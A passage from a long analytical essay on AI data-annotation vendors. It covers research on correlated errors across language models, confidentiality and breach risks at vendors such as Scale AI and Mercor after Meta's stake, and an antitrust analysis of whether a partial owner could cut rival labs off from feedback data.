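Kim and colleagues also made one of the largest comparisons of errors across models. They compared 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models were both wrong on Helm, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

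Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. The small effect of sharing a company does not rule out an effect of sharing a vendor, since competing labs buy from the same vendors and the comparison did not include vendors. Some agreement would also occur without any common training, because a plausible wrong answer can mislead models trained separately. The test format can also increase agreement. Ali (2026) studied 24 models in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* and traced much of the apparent structure in their errors to a preference for certain answer letters, driven mainly by one small model.

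Studies without multiple-choice answers also find shared errors, though to different degrees. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), different models' errors on rough numerical estimates correlated at 0.59, so thirty estimates were equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions correlated at 0.77 on average. The paper cites other research for the usual range among human forecasters, 0.1 to 0.3. However, a surprising outcome on any question would make all forecasters wrong in the same direction.

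*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that the errors of Claude and Gemini correlated at only 0.12 across 62 tasks, while those of a group of other models averaged 0.90. In the forecasting study, the correlation between Claude and Gemini was 0.74. Anthropic and Google buy from several of the same vendors, so common suppliers alone do not make their models' errors similar on every task.

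### The "Artificial Hivemind"

Models can also give similar answers to requests that have no wrong answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor about time. Each model answered each request 50 times. They converted the answers into numerical representations of their meaning and measured similarity on a scale where unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2.

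Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. For each request, the researchers took the 50 most similar answers from 25 models. On average, these came from about eight models, whereas all 50 would have come from one if every model had its own distinct style. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, made by different companies, used several identical phrases to advertise a phone case.

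Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same request will look similar even if they express different ideas, because they share a subject and format. In the original data, such pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 percent exceeded 0.8, the threshold that Jiang and colleagues had used for strong similarity. With a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61 percent of all pairs had exceeded that threshold. An effect therefore remains, but it is much smaller than the comparison with unrelated answers suggests.

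The dispute is partly about what to compare models with. In the new tests by Schaeffer and colleagues, 80.5 percent of 750 metaphors compared time to a river, but people have used that metaphor since antiquity. Neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one from crowdworkers but gave up because they suspected AI had written most of the submissions.

### Other explanations for the similarity

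Labs train their models on much of the same public text before they buy any feedback. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested the openly documented Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 models after each stage of post-training. Each model's answers were already very similar to one another after training on example answers, and preference training made them only slightly more similar.

Fortier and colleagues also induced repetitive answers in models without post-training. When they began a prompt with a chatbot's cheerful greeting, the Llama 3.1 base model compared time to a river in 87 percent of its metaphors. Fine-tuning could strengthen such habits more easily than create new ones. After training on a single example comparing time to a sandwich, the model did not learn the comparison and wrote about a river 48 percent of the time. It learned the comparison when the example was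 repeated five to seven times.

This is good evidence that one model can become repetitive without human feedback. It is weaker evidence that pretraining makes different models agree, because the OLMo 3 and Qwen3 base models usually compared time to a thief. A vendor effect would also appear in thousands of judgments, so the repeated example is a closer comparison than the single one.

Two experiments that hold the training data fixed also suggest that pretraining matters. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, 2025) fine-tuned two base models on each other's instruction data and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, 2026) trained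 reward models on identical preference data but different base models. Those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", and those built on Meta's Llama to words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom". Two labs that buy the same feedback can therefore end up with different reward models.

Post-training still affects what models prefer. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models favored the output of their own base model, but that the source of the preference data also changed what they favored. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) compared Llama 3.1-70B with Hermes 3.1, which has the same base weights but different post-training. Their preferences over 15 outcomes correlated at only 0.05, while Llama's correlated at about 0.6 with those of DeepSeek, GLM and GPT. This would fit shared feedback among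 the larger developers, but Hermes gave a usable answer only 37 percent of the time, so its measured preferences are unreliable.

Imitation is another possible cause. Labs train models on answers written by other models, and the new models can pick up the same habits. Jiang and colleagues mention that shared data pipelines and contamination by AI-written text might explain the similarity they found, but they did not test either. Imitation could also explain why OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 were repetitive before preference training, since models write many of the example answers in such recipes. Even base models may have picked up chatbots' habits from text on the internet.

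Labs may also use the same AI model as a judge. Its biases would act like a vendor effect, and collecting a million more of its judgments would not remove them. Annotators who copy a chatbot's verdicts could create the same problem at several vendors.

### A study that could separate the causes

None of these studies varies the vendor while holding everything else fixed. An experiment could do so by giving several vendors the same prompts, pairs of answers and instructions. Each vendor would supply two batches of judgments from separate groups of annotators. The researchers would then train at least two base models on each batch, several times over, and compare the models' errors on questions with independently verified answers.

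Comparing models built on different base models would show the vendor's effect most clearly. If their errors correlated at 0.50 when their feedback came from separate batches by the same vendor, and at 0.45 when it came from different vendors, sharing a vendor would have added 0.05. The batches must be separate because the similarity might otherwise come from a few individual annotators. Comparing models that share a base model but not a vendor would show the effect of pretraining.

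The researchers could measure imitation by repeating the experiment with and without model-written example answers, and the effect of a common AI judge by using one in place of the annotators. They would also have to stop annotators from using chatbots.

*Learning to Predict Usage Options of Product Reviews with LLM-Generated Labels* (2024) used part of this design. Experts, two vendors and language models labeled the same product reviews, and the researchers trained identical models on each set of labels. They compared the models' accuracy, but a test of shared errors would also need to record which mistakes the models had in common. Even a full study could estimate s_v² only roughly, because there are few large vendors to sample.

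The size of the vendor effect on models will remain unknown until someone runs such an experiment. Models clearly share errors, and pretraining probably explains a substantial part of this. Shared annotators could add to the overlap, most plausibly on questions of tone, caution and taste, where feedback influences models more than facts learned from text do.

### When a common source helps

Sharing a vendor can also spread good practice. If a vendor learns that its annotators reward confident but false answers and trains them to check sources, every customer benefits. Bommasani and colleagues make a similar point about shared datasets and models, where one improvement reaches all the users, who also share the cost.

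The formula for false agreement shows when this benefit outweighs the loss of independence. Suppose two labs use different mediocre vendors, and each lab's model accepts 20 percent of false claims, with an error correlation of 0.2. Both models then accept the same 7.2 percent of false claims. If the labs move to one excellent vendor, each model might accept only 10 percent, while the correlation rises to 0.5. Both would then accept the same 5.5 percent, so they would share fewer errors even though their errors had become more correlated.

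Experimental results also suggest that reducing the correlation between models' errors is not always worthwhile. Gorbett and colleagues paired 15 open models and found that pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent under another way of reading the models' judgments. In hiring simulations by Kim and colleagues, firms got the best employees when they used the newest language models, which were more accurate than a random selection of models but also more correlated.

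The case for a common standard is strongest where people can establish the right answer, as with a drug dose or a program that must run. Annotators can then learn to make fewer mistakes, and labs can check whether they have. On a question such as how cautious a chatbot should be, a common standard may replace several defensible answers with one vendor's usual answer. A lab could not detect this by comparing its model with others trained on the same vendor's judgments.

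## What vendors know about their customers, and what Meta's stake in Scale AI changed

Labs that share a vendor may end up sharing secrets as well as errors. Annotators have to see a model's answers to judge them and read a lab's standards to apply them, so the vendor learns something about the lab's plans from every order. The largest vendors work for several competing labs at once and collect this information from all of them.

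### What a job reveals

A competitor who saw a vendor's project files could learn a good deal about the customer. The inferences in this table are plausible guesses, not documented cases.

| What the vendor handles | What a competitor could infer |
|---|---|
| Answers from an unreleased model | How capable the next model is and how close it is to release |
| Prompts | Which languages, professions and uses the lab is working on |
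| Guidelines for annotators | How the lab wants its model to behave, including which requests it should refuse |
| Rubrics and graders | What the lab counts as success, in enough detail to train another model |
| Tasks the model keeps failing | Where the model is weak and which of the lab's customers might switch |
| Size and timing of orders | How much the lab spends on a skill and when its priorities change |

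Even a small leak can be informative. Suppose a lab has annotators compare its unreleased model with a competitor's current one. Someone who sees n of the results, and can tell which model wrote which answer, can estimate the new model's win rate, p, with a margin of error of about

2 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If two models are evenly matched, 100 comparisons give a margin of error of 10 percentage points, and 400 give 5. The average annotator in Anthropic's 2022 data made 1,473 comparisons, enough for a margin of less than 3 points. One annotator could therefore learn whether a new model was clearly ahead. Guidelines are even easier to take away, because an annotator can remember the main rules without copying anything.

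Spending figures can also reveal a customer's plans. According to Verdict, which cites Reuters, Google bought $150 million of services from Scale in 2024 and set aside $200 million for human-annotated data in 2025. A single annotation cost up to $100. A competitor with these numbers could work out that Google meant to spend a third more and would get at least two million annotations. It could not calculate Google's total spending, because Google also used other vendors.

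Some of this information goes out of date quickly. A new model's answers stop being secret when the lab releases the model, since anyone can then ask it questions. Rubrics and guidelines probably stay valuable for longer because a competitor can apply them to its own models.

Information can leave a vendor in at least four ways: an owner may look at it, an employee may take it to a new job, an annotator may use it while working for another lab, or an attacker may steal it. Leaks through annotators are the hardest to document. Someone who has spent a month applying one lab's rules on medical advice will still remember them when grading another lab's model. The annotator might forget where an idea came from, so the leak could go unnoticed. Vendors reduce this risk by hiding customers' names, as Mercor did with Katya, but annotators may recognize a chatbot from its style.

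### Meta buys almost half of Scale

The fear that an owner might look at customers' information became concrete in June 2025, when Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) describes the stake as non-voting. The price valued Scale at about $29 billion, up from an earlier valuation of $14 billion. According to Semafor, part of the money was an advance payment for data.

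Alexandr Wang, Scale's co-founder and chief executive, left to lead Meta's work on "superintelligence", its term for AI that would surpass human intelligence. Only a small number of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees were expected to follow him. Jason Droege, the chief strategy officer, became interim chief executive, and Wang kept a seat on Scale's board.

Wang's two positions gave competitors more reason to worry than Meta's shares in Scale did. He had run a company that handled orders from Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, and he was now responsible for building models to compete with theirs. No rule Scale adopted afterward could remove what he already knew. How much he knew is not public, and as chief executive of a company that size, he may not have read any customer's guidelines.

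### Which customers left

Google was Scale's largest customer and accounted for about 17 percent of its 2024 revenue. Verdict, citing Reuters, reported that Google planned to end the relationship and had begun talking to Scale's competitors about reassigning the work. Microsoft and xAI were considering leaving too. AI developers feared that the data they shared with Scale could expose their strategies to a rival.

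OpenAI changed its public position within days. On June 16, Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI*, reported that OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had told a conference in Paris just after the deal that the company would keep working with Scale. "We don't want to ice the ecosystem," she said. Three days later, Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*, quoted a spokesperson confirming that the work was ending. The spokesperson said Scale had supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data and that OpenAI had begun winding down the relationship before the deal. Over the previous 6 to 12 months, OpenAI had concluded that Scale lacked the expertise it needed.

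OpenAI's explanation is credible because Forbes had already reported the winding down, though the deal may have hastened it. Google's departure is better evidence of the deal's effect because Google had planned to spend more with Scale that year, although the report relied on unnamed sources. Neither company said that Scale had leaked anything, but the possibility of a leak can be reason enough for a lab with other suppliers to leave.

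### Scale's assurances to customers

Scale responded on June 18. In *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*, Lennon and Levinson (2025) promised that Scale would not give Meta access to its internal systems or to customers' confidential information. They wrote that Scale kept each customer's data and operations isolated, that Meta's contract contained the same restrictions as other customers' contracts, and that Wang would have no part in day-to-day management. Scale's conflict-of-interest rules included recusal, meaning that a director stays out of a matter when taking part could expose sensitive information.

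Two weeks later, Droege told Bloomberg that Meta, a customer since 2019, had no "preferential access" to anything (*Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal*, 2025).

Reporting on the deal and on Scale's later history has produced no evidence that Meta saw rivals' data. This is only mildly reassuring, because a conversation between former colleagues would leave no record, and Scale had less new information about its biggest customers to protect once they began leaving. Scale also gave its assurances while it was trying to keep its customers. Lennon and Levinson pointed to outside checks, including security testing and certification under SOC 2, a standard for auditing how service companies protect data. Such audits cover systems and procedures, so they cannot show what a director remembers or discusses.

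### Scale at the end of 2026

About a month after the deal, Scale cut roughly 14 percent of its workforce. It has since moved toward building AI systems for large companies and governments. In July 2026 it named Francis deSouza, previously chief operating officer of Google Cloud, as chief executive. *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026) reports that Scale's applications business was on course to overtake its data business within 18 months.

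*Meta-backed Scale AI hires former Spotify CFO Paul Vogel* (Estrada, 2026) describes Wang as both Scale's chair and Meta's chief AI officer. In 2025, Scale had compared his role to that of any outside director. A chair usually has more influence than an ordinary director over what a board discusses, so customers now have more reason to ask how recusal works in practice.

In early December 2026, Scale laid off dozens of people from its frontier data team, which helps labs refine and evaluate their models. A Scale spokesperson said the company was still investing in this business and was restructuring the team to serve "AI lab and enterprise customers". In *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, Faisal (2026) links the cuts to Scale losing customers after Meta's investment, but also to labs doing more data work themselves and asking for more specialized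 evaluation, so the Meta deal is only one possible cause.

It is unclear which labs still buy from Scale. Meta does, and Estrada also names the accounting firm EY, the Mayo Clinic and the US Department of War as customers, but no other major lab. Faisal writes that the frontier data team serves OpenAI and Google, but quotes neither lab. That is hard to reconcile with the reports from 2025, unless some work continued or one of the companies returned. It is not publicly known whether Microsoft and xAI still buy anything.

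Meta also used vendors other than Scale. TechCrunch's *Cracks are forming in Meta’s partnership with Scale AI* cites five people who said TBD Labs, a Meta unit training the company's upcoming models, was also using Mercor and Surge. Several sources said the unit's researchers considered Scale's data low quality and preferred the two competitors. The sources were anonymous, but their account fits the fact that Meta remained a big Mercor customer until the breach in March 2026. Nolan judged at the time of the deal that Meta's main gain was Wang himself. Owning almost half of Scale also did not protect Meta's secrets, because Meta still had to show its work to vendors that served its competitors.

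### Project documents that anyone could open

Business Insider found in 2025 that Scale had also exposed customers' information by managing projects for Google, Meta and xAI in public Google Docs, which anyone with the link could open. Contractors called the system "incredibly janky". TechRepublic reports that the journalists reviewed 85 documents running to thousands of pages. The documents included training data, internal instructions and at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google.

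Scale's promise to keep each customer's data isolated did little to protect these files, which anyone with a link could open. A competitor could have read them without a stake in Scale, for example if an annotator had forwarded a link. No report shows that a competitor did, but journalists opened the files, which makes them better evidence of weak protection than anything known about Meta's stake.

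Outsiders could also edit some of the files, which put the integrity of the feedback at risk as well as its secrecy. Someone could have changed a project's instructions, and annotators might have unknowingly followed the new version. The lab would then have received judgments based on someone else's standard. TechRepublic does not report that anyone did this.

### Employees who change companies

Vendors hire from one another, and their staff know a lot about customers. In September 2025 Scale sued Mercor and Eugene Ling, Scale's former head of engagement management, who had joined Mercor the previous month. According to Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025), the complaint alleged that Ling had downloaded more than 100 confidential documents, including strategies for a large customer, and shared them with Mercor. The complaint also said that Mercor's lawyer had conceded that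 Ling was working on that customer's account. Bloomberg's *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft* (2025) adds an allegation that Ling met Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, while still working at Scale.

Mercor's co-founder Surya Midha acknowledged that Ling had old Scale documents in a personal Google Drive, but said that Mercor had never accessed them and had no interest in Scale's trade secrets. The two companies disagreed about whether Mercor had used the documents. Mercor had offered to have Ling destroy them, but Scale's spokesperson replied that this would destroy evidence.

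Scale sued to protect its own business, but a plan for serving a large customer probably also describes what that customer wants to buy, so the customer's secrets may have leaked too. A lab whose secrets leak this way depends on its former vendor to notice the leak and decide whether to sue.

The law offers less protection when an employee takes knowledge instead of documents. In June 2026, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, dismissed for the second time a suit in which xAI accused OpenAI of poaching employees and encouraging them to steal confidential information. She held that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft of trade secrets, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Another court might rule differently, and the case concerned two labs, not a vendor. But her reasoning would make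 it difficult to sue over what someone like Wang or Ling remembers.

### The attack on Mercor

The largest known exposure, at Mercor, began with third-party software. In March 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP attacked Trivy, a widely used security scanner, and obtained the credentials of a maintainer of LiteLLM, a free library that connects applications to AI services. The group used these credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which stayed online for about 40 minutes and collected passwords and access keys from the computers that installed them. Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected.

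A second group, Lapsus$, then claimed to have Mercor's data and put it up for auction. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and roughly three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. The data may have included the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people, and one of those affected filed a class action on April 1.

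On these figures, almost three-quarters of the data was interviews and identity documents, from which a competitor would learn little about how to train a model. But the most valuable information may take up the least space. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that samples published by Lapsus$ appeared to contain Slack messages and internal tickets, where staff might discuss a customer's project. Reports that the attackers had obtained customers' datasets and details of secret projects were unconfirmed. Kannegieter writes in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that no outsider knows how much annotated data or process information leaked.

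Kannegieter gives a reported price of $1 million for a non-exclusive copy and says Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. A competitor might have been interested because, if the files contained even a day's worth of usable expert work, it would have paid less for that work than Mercor had.

Labs responded differently. Meta reportedly suspended its work with Mercor because it was worried about its training methods, and 茄子 wrote in late July that the pause was still in force. OpenAI investigated but did not stop its projects. Anthropic made no public comment, and Google was reportedly assessing the damage. Meta's pause doesn't necessarily mean it had lost more than the others, since it also bought from Surge and Scale and may have found it easier to do without Mercor.

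The attack also shows a disadvantage of using several vendors. Suppose each vendor has a 5 percent chance of a serious breach in a year, independently of the others. A lab with one vendor then has a 5 percent chance of being affected, and a lab with four has a 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent, chance. If each of the four handles a quarter of the projects, a single breach exposes only a quarter of them, so the expected share of exposed projects is 5 percent in both cases. But if the lab gives all four the same guidelines, a single breach reveals those guidelines in full. Using more vendors therefore makes shared guidelines harder to keep secret, even though it reduces the errors in feedback, as the earlier formula for variance shows.

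A breach does more damage to the industry when labs share a vendor. An attacker needs only one successful attack to learn about four labs when they all use Mercor, but would need four if each lab used a different vendor.

### Sales to Chinese labs

A vendor can also pass on what it has learned from one customer without a leak, by selling similar products to another. Several American vendors that supply OpenAI, Google or Anthropic also sell to Chinese labs. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) summarizes investigations by Forbes and the newsletter ChinaTalk. Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling companies. The figure is rough, since it came from two entrepreneurs who had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance.

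ChinaTalk linked nine vendors, including Mercor, Surge, Turing and Invisible, to work for Chinese labs, though the type of work and the strength of the evidence varied. Data ChinaTalk reviewed indicated that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba, the maker of the Qwen models. Analysts at SemiAnalysis believe that Surge sold environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that the environments played a major role in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6.

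In a guide published in September 2026, Mercor reported that it had further trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on 1,928 tasks written by Mercor's specialists. On a separate test of 480 tasks, the share that the model solved at the first attempt rose from 16.11 to 27.29 percent. Mercor chose the test itself, and the guide does not mention a sale to Alibaba. The result still suggests that fewer than two thousand well-made tasks can noticeably improve a model on similar work.

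China is a small market for Mercor. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk, summarizing Forbes, puts Chinese labs' share of Mercor's second-quarter revenue at about 2 percent. Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, reports that Foody said in December 2026 that Chinese customers provided less than 1 percent. The two figures may refer to different periods. AfterQuery, a smaller vendor, reportedly earns at least $50 million a year from Chinese customers. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor will open an office in Asia in 2027 and hopes to attract customers there, including Chinese developers.

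The main dispute is whether these sales transfer American labs' methods. Founders of micro1 and Scale publicly criticized Mercor over the sales, and Foody denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. The critics compete with Mercor and would gain if labs stopped trusting it. No public evidence shows that Mercor gave an American customer's files to a Chinese one.

Methods could still spread indirectly. Forbes reported that buying standardized datasets could spare Chinese labs some experiments on training methods. If a vendor has learned from American orders which kinds of tasks improve a model, its catalog will reflect that knowledge. The Chinese buyer then benefits from experiments that other labs paid for, even if the vendor has kept every confidentiality agreement.

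Some Americans want the government to intervene. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, argues that US policy restricts sales of advanced chips to China but ignores training data, and that existing law would allow the government to stop training data sales too. King (2026), in *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*, reports that Representative Michael McCaul wants vendors to give up Chinese customers if they hope to win government contracts. The concern is most serious for data that could teach a model to attack computer systems or work with dangerous organisms. Tencent's requests reportedly included data on cybersecurity and self-improving AI, but ChinaTalk did not establish that any reported sale covered cybersecurity or biology.

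### What firewalls and confidentiality terms can stop

A business firewall is a set of rules and technical barriers that keeps one customer's information from people who work for another customer or for the vendor's owners. A vendor might store each lab's files separately, limit access to staff on that lab's projects, and record who opens each file. These measures work well against people who are merely curious. If a Meta employee asked for Google's rubrics, someone at Scale would have to break a rule to share them, and the access records might later reveal it.

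A firewall protects only information that stays inside it, and Scale's staff had made documents public by sharing them through open links to work faster. A firewall may also let through an attacker who uses stolen credentials and looks like an authorized user. What employees remember is harder to control. Separating teams can limit what each employee learns, but senior managers usually oversee several accounts, and a specialist in a rare field may be the only suitable person for two competing labs.

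Confidentiality agreements work mainly by deterrence, since a lab can sue only after a leak, and only if it discovers the leak and can prove where it came from. An annotator who earned $21 an hour could never pay for the damage that leaked guidelines might cause, so the risk of losing future work probably matters more than the risk of a lawsuit. Agreements with vendors have more force because a vendor has money and a reputation to lose. A contract can forbid a vendor to resell a dataset, but it can't as easily forbid the vendor to improve through experience. Labs might not want such a ban anyway, since each benefits from what the vendor learned on other labs' projects.

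Stricter terms can make feedback worse. If a lab barred its annotators from working for competitors for six months after a project, experts would ask for more money or refuse the job. Refusals would shrink the pool of experts in fields where it is already small. The vendor would also gain bargaining power over those who accepted.

Labs can also tell annotators less, but annotators who don't know what a model is for will find it harder to judge cases the instructions don't cover. Explaining the reasons for the rules more fully helps annotators apply them, but it also means a competitor could learn more from a stolen copy of the instructions.

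## Whether an owner could cut rivals off from feedback data

A lab that owns part of a data vendor could look at its competitors' projects, and it could also have the vendor refuse their orders, charge them more or give them weaker annotators. Economists call it input foreclosure when a firm, after a vertical acquisition, denies rivals an input they need or worsens its price or quality. Competition authorities have a standard test for this risk, which helps in judging what Meta could do with its 49 percent stake in Scale.

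### The test and the rules in force

The test for foreclosure has three parts. The merged company must be able to restrict its rivals' access to the input, it must have an incentive to do so, and the restriction must harm competition in the market where the rivals sell. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE sulle concentrazioni fra imprese* (2026), a draft of new EU merger guidelines dated 30 April, requires all three.

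American authorities examine much the same things. *Guideline 5* of the 2023 Merger Guidelines, issued by the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), directs officials to consider whether rivals have good substitutes for the input, how badly they need it, how much they matter to competition, and how closely they compete with the merged company. Close competition strengthens the incentive to cut rivals off, because customers who leave a weakened rival are more likely to go to the merged company.

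The US guidelines appear to still be in force in December 2026, under a different administration from the one that wrote them. In February 2025 the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, told staff in *Merger Guidelines* (2025) to keep using them. The Department of Justice's antitrust leaders also confirmed them, according to WilmerHale's *Here to Stay?* (2025).

The EU's current rules for mergers between companies at different levels of a supply chain date from 2008. On 7 December 2026 the Commission adopted replacements that will apply to mergers notified from 1 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026). EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026) lists updated guidance on foreclosure among the changes, along with more detail on the benefits companies may claim for a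 merger. The April draft gives the fullest account of the new approach to foreclosure, although the final wording may differ. The Commission planned to apply the draft's core elements even before adoption, according to A&O Shearman's *EU merger control reimagined*.

### From refusal to weaker annotators

Foreclosure is total if the vendor refuses to sell to a rival and partial if it keeps selling but on worse terms. A vendor could charge a rival lab more for physicians, start the rival's projects after the owner's, or assign it newly recruited annotators while experienced ones work for the owner. It could also offer a new kind of RL environment to the owner six months before anyone else. Under the EU draft, withholding an improvement counts as worse access if rivals could have expected to get it without the merger.

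The US case against Illumina shows why courts take seriously subtler methods than refusing to sell. Illumina makes DNA sequencing machines and bought Grail, which was developing a blood test for many kinds of cancer. Companies developing competing tests depended on Illumina's machines. A federal appeals court found in 2023 that Illumina could hurt these companies while still selling to them, for example by "making late deliveries or subtly reducing the level of support services". The Department of Justice quotes this passage in its guideline.

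Subtle reductions in quality would be especially hard to detect in feedback data. Suppose a vendor replaces annotators who judge 90 percent of comparisons correctly with annotators who judge 87 percent correctly. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop at the 5 percent significance level, the lab would need about 1,800 judgments with known answers from before the change and another 1,800 from after it. Even then, it could not tell whether the vendor had acted on purpose or had hired too fast.

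### What a refusal costs and who pays

A vendor that refuses work loses the profit it would have made on it. If Scale had been due to receive all of Google's $200 million annotation budget for 2025, refusing the work would have cost it $60 million, at an assumed margin of 30 percent (close to Mercor's). An owner with 49 percent of the shares would bear $29.4 million of that loss, and the other shareholders the remaining $30.6 million.

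The gain goes to the owner's own business. The European Commission estimates such gains from the departure rate, which is the share of the rival's customers who leave, and the diversion ratio, which is the share of those who switch to the merged company. Suppose the rival earns $10 billion a year from its AI products, worse feedback drives away 3 percent of that business, a quarter of it goes to the owner, and the owner makes a 60 percent profit on the new sales. The gain is then

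$10 billion × 0.03 × 0.25 × 0.6 = $45 million

| | Share of the vendor's loss | Gain from weaker rivals | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of 100% | $60 million | $45 million | −$15 million |
| Owner of 49% | $29.4 million | $45 million | +$15.6 million |
| Holders of the other 51% | $30.6 million | none | −$30.6 million |

A full owner would keep supplying the rival, but a 49 percent owner would prefer to refuse, because the other shareholders would bear more than half of the damage. With these figures, refusing becomes profitable for the 49 percent owner once the rival loses about 2 percent of its business, and for a full owner once it loses 4 percent.

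The cost of refusing also depends on what the vendor can do with the annotators it frees. If the vendor could sell half of their time to other customers at the same margin, the loss would fall to $30 million and even a full owner would gain from a refusal. The EU draft describes this effect for inputs with several uses. Human feedback has many uses, since banks and software companies also buy it, and demand is growing.

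A rival that buys a large share of the vendor's output has some protection against being cut off. When the European Commission reviewed Microsoft's purchase of the game publisher Activision in 2023, it concluded that Microsoft had no incentive to keep Activision's games off Sony's PlayStation. PlayStation had about four times as many buyers in Europe as Microsoft's Xbox, so Microsoft would have lost too many sales. Refusing Google, Scale's largest customer, would similarly have lost Scale a lot of revenue. Refusing a small lab would lose less revenue, though the owner would usually gain less from weakening it.

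An owner may also profit without refusing to supply a rival, because the possibility of a refusal can raise the rival's price. Before a merger, a breakdown in price talks would cost the vendor $60 million. For a full owner, the $45 million gain would reduce that loss to $15 million, so the vendor could hold out for a higher price. If the two sides split the benefits of a deal equally, the rival's price would rise by half of the $45 million, from $200 million to $222.5 million.

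The US government made this kind of argument when it tried to stop AT&T from buying Time Warner. AT&T owned the television service DirecTV, and Time Warner owned channels that DirecTV's competitors wanted to carry. If a competitor lost the channels, some of its subscribers might move to DirecTV, which would let the merged company demand higher fees. The government lost in 2018. *Vertical Merger Enforcement in the Draft Merger Guidelines* (Salop and Sturiale, 2023) reports that the judge accepted the companies' argument that the added incentive was too small to matter.

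A case about feedback data would face the same difficulty. The $45 million figure relies on an invented departure rate of 3 percent. To estimate the real rate, an authority would have to know how much losing feedback worsens a model and how many customers leave as a result. Internal documents may therefore matter more than calculations. The Department of Justice considers a company's own plans to limit rivals' access highly informative, but treats the absence of such plans as weaker evidence.

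### Ownership without control

A 49 percent owner's stronger incentive matters only if that owner can decide whom the vendor serves. Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop's *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (2000) separates a shareholder's financial interest in a company from its control over the company's decisions. The paper deals mainly with stakes in direct competitors. It shows that a partial owner with full control can do more harm than a complete merger, because the owner bears only part of the losses it causes the company it controls.

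If the owner's stake were purely financial, however, the vendor's managers would continue to accept profitable orders from the owner's rivals, because the managers gain nothing when those rivals suffer. The owner would benefit from these orders too. On the assumptions above, Meta would have earned $29.4 million from Google's $200 million of work, and it lost that income if Google took the whole order elsewhere. Such a stake therefore gives Meta a reason to want Google as Scale's customer, though Meta would have to weigh that against any advantage from a weaker Google.

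Meta's stake carries no votes, so formally it is close to the passive case. But Meta has other possible sources of influence. Wang chairs Scale's board while working for Meta, which is also a large customer, and a vendor that fears losing such a customer may put its projects first without being told to. Directors generally owe duties to all of a company's shareholders, and the owners of the other 51 percent could object if refusing to supply rivals cost them $30.6 million. They would find it harder to object if Scale shifted good annotators toward Meta, because managers could defend that as ordinary service to a big customer.

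### The double markup

A standard defense of vertical mergers is that they can lower prices. When a vendor and a lab are separate companies, the vendor adds its profit to the price of feedback, and the lab adds its own when it sells the finished product. Economists call this a double markup. A merged company can get feedback without the first markup, so it may find it profitable to charge less and sell more.

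On the assumed margin, Scale charges customers $100 for work that costs it $70 to supply. If Meta owned all of Scale, it could treat the cost as $70. With 49 percent, it still pays $100 but has a $14.70 share of Scale's profit, so its effective cost is $85.30. In comments on the EU reform, the International Center for Law & Economics argues that this benefit is frequently automatic, whereas harm requires a further decision to foreclose rivals, which is often unprofitable.

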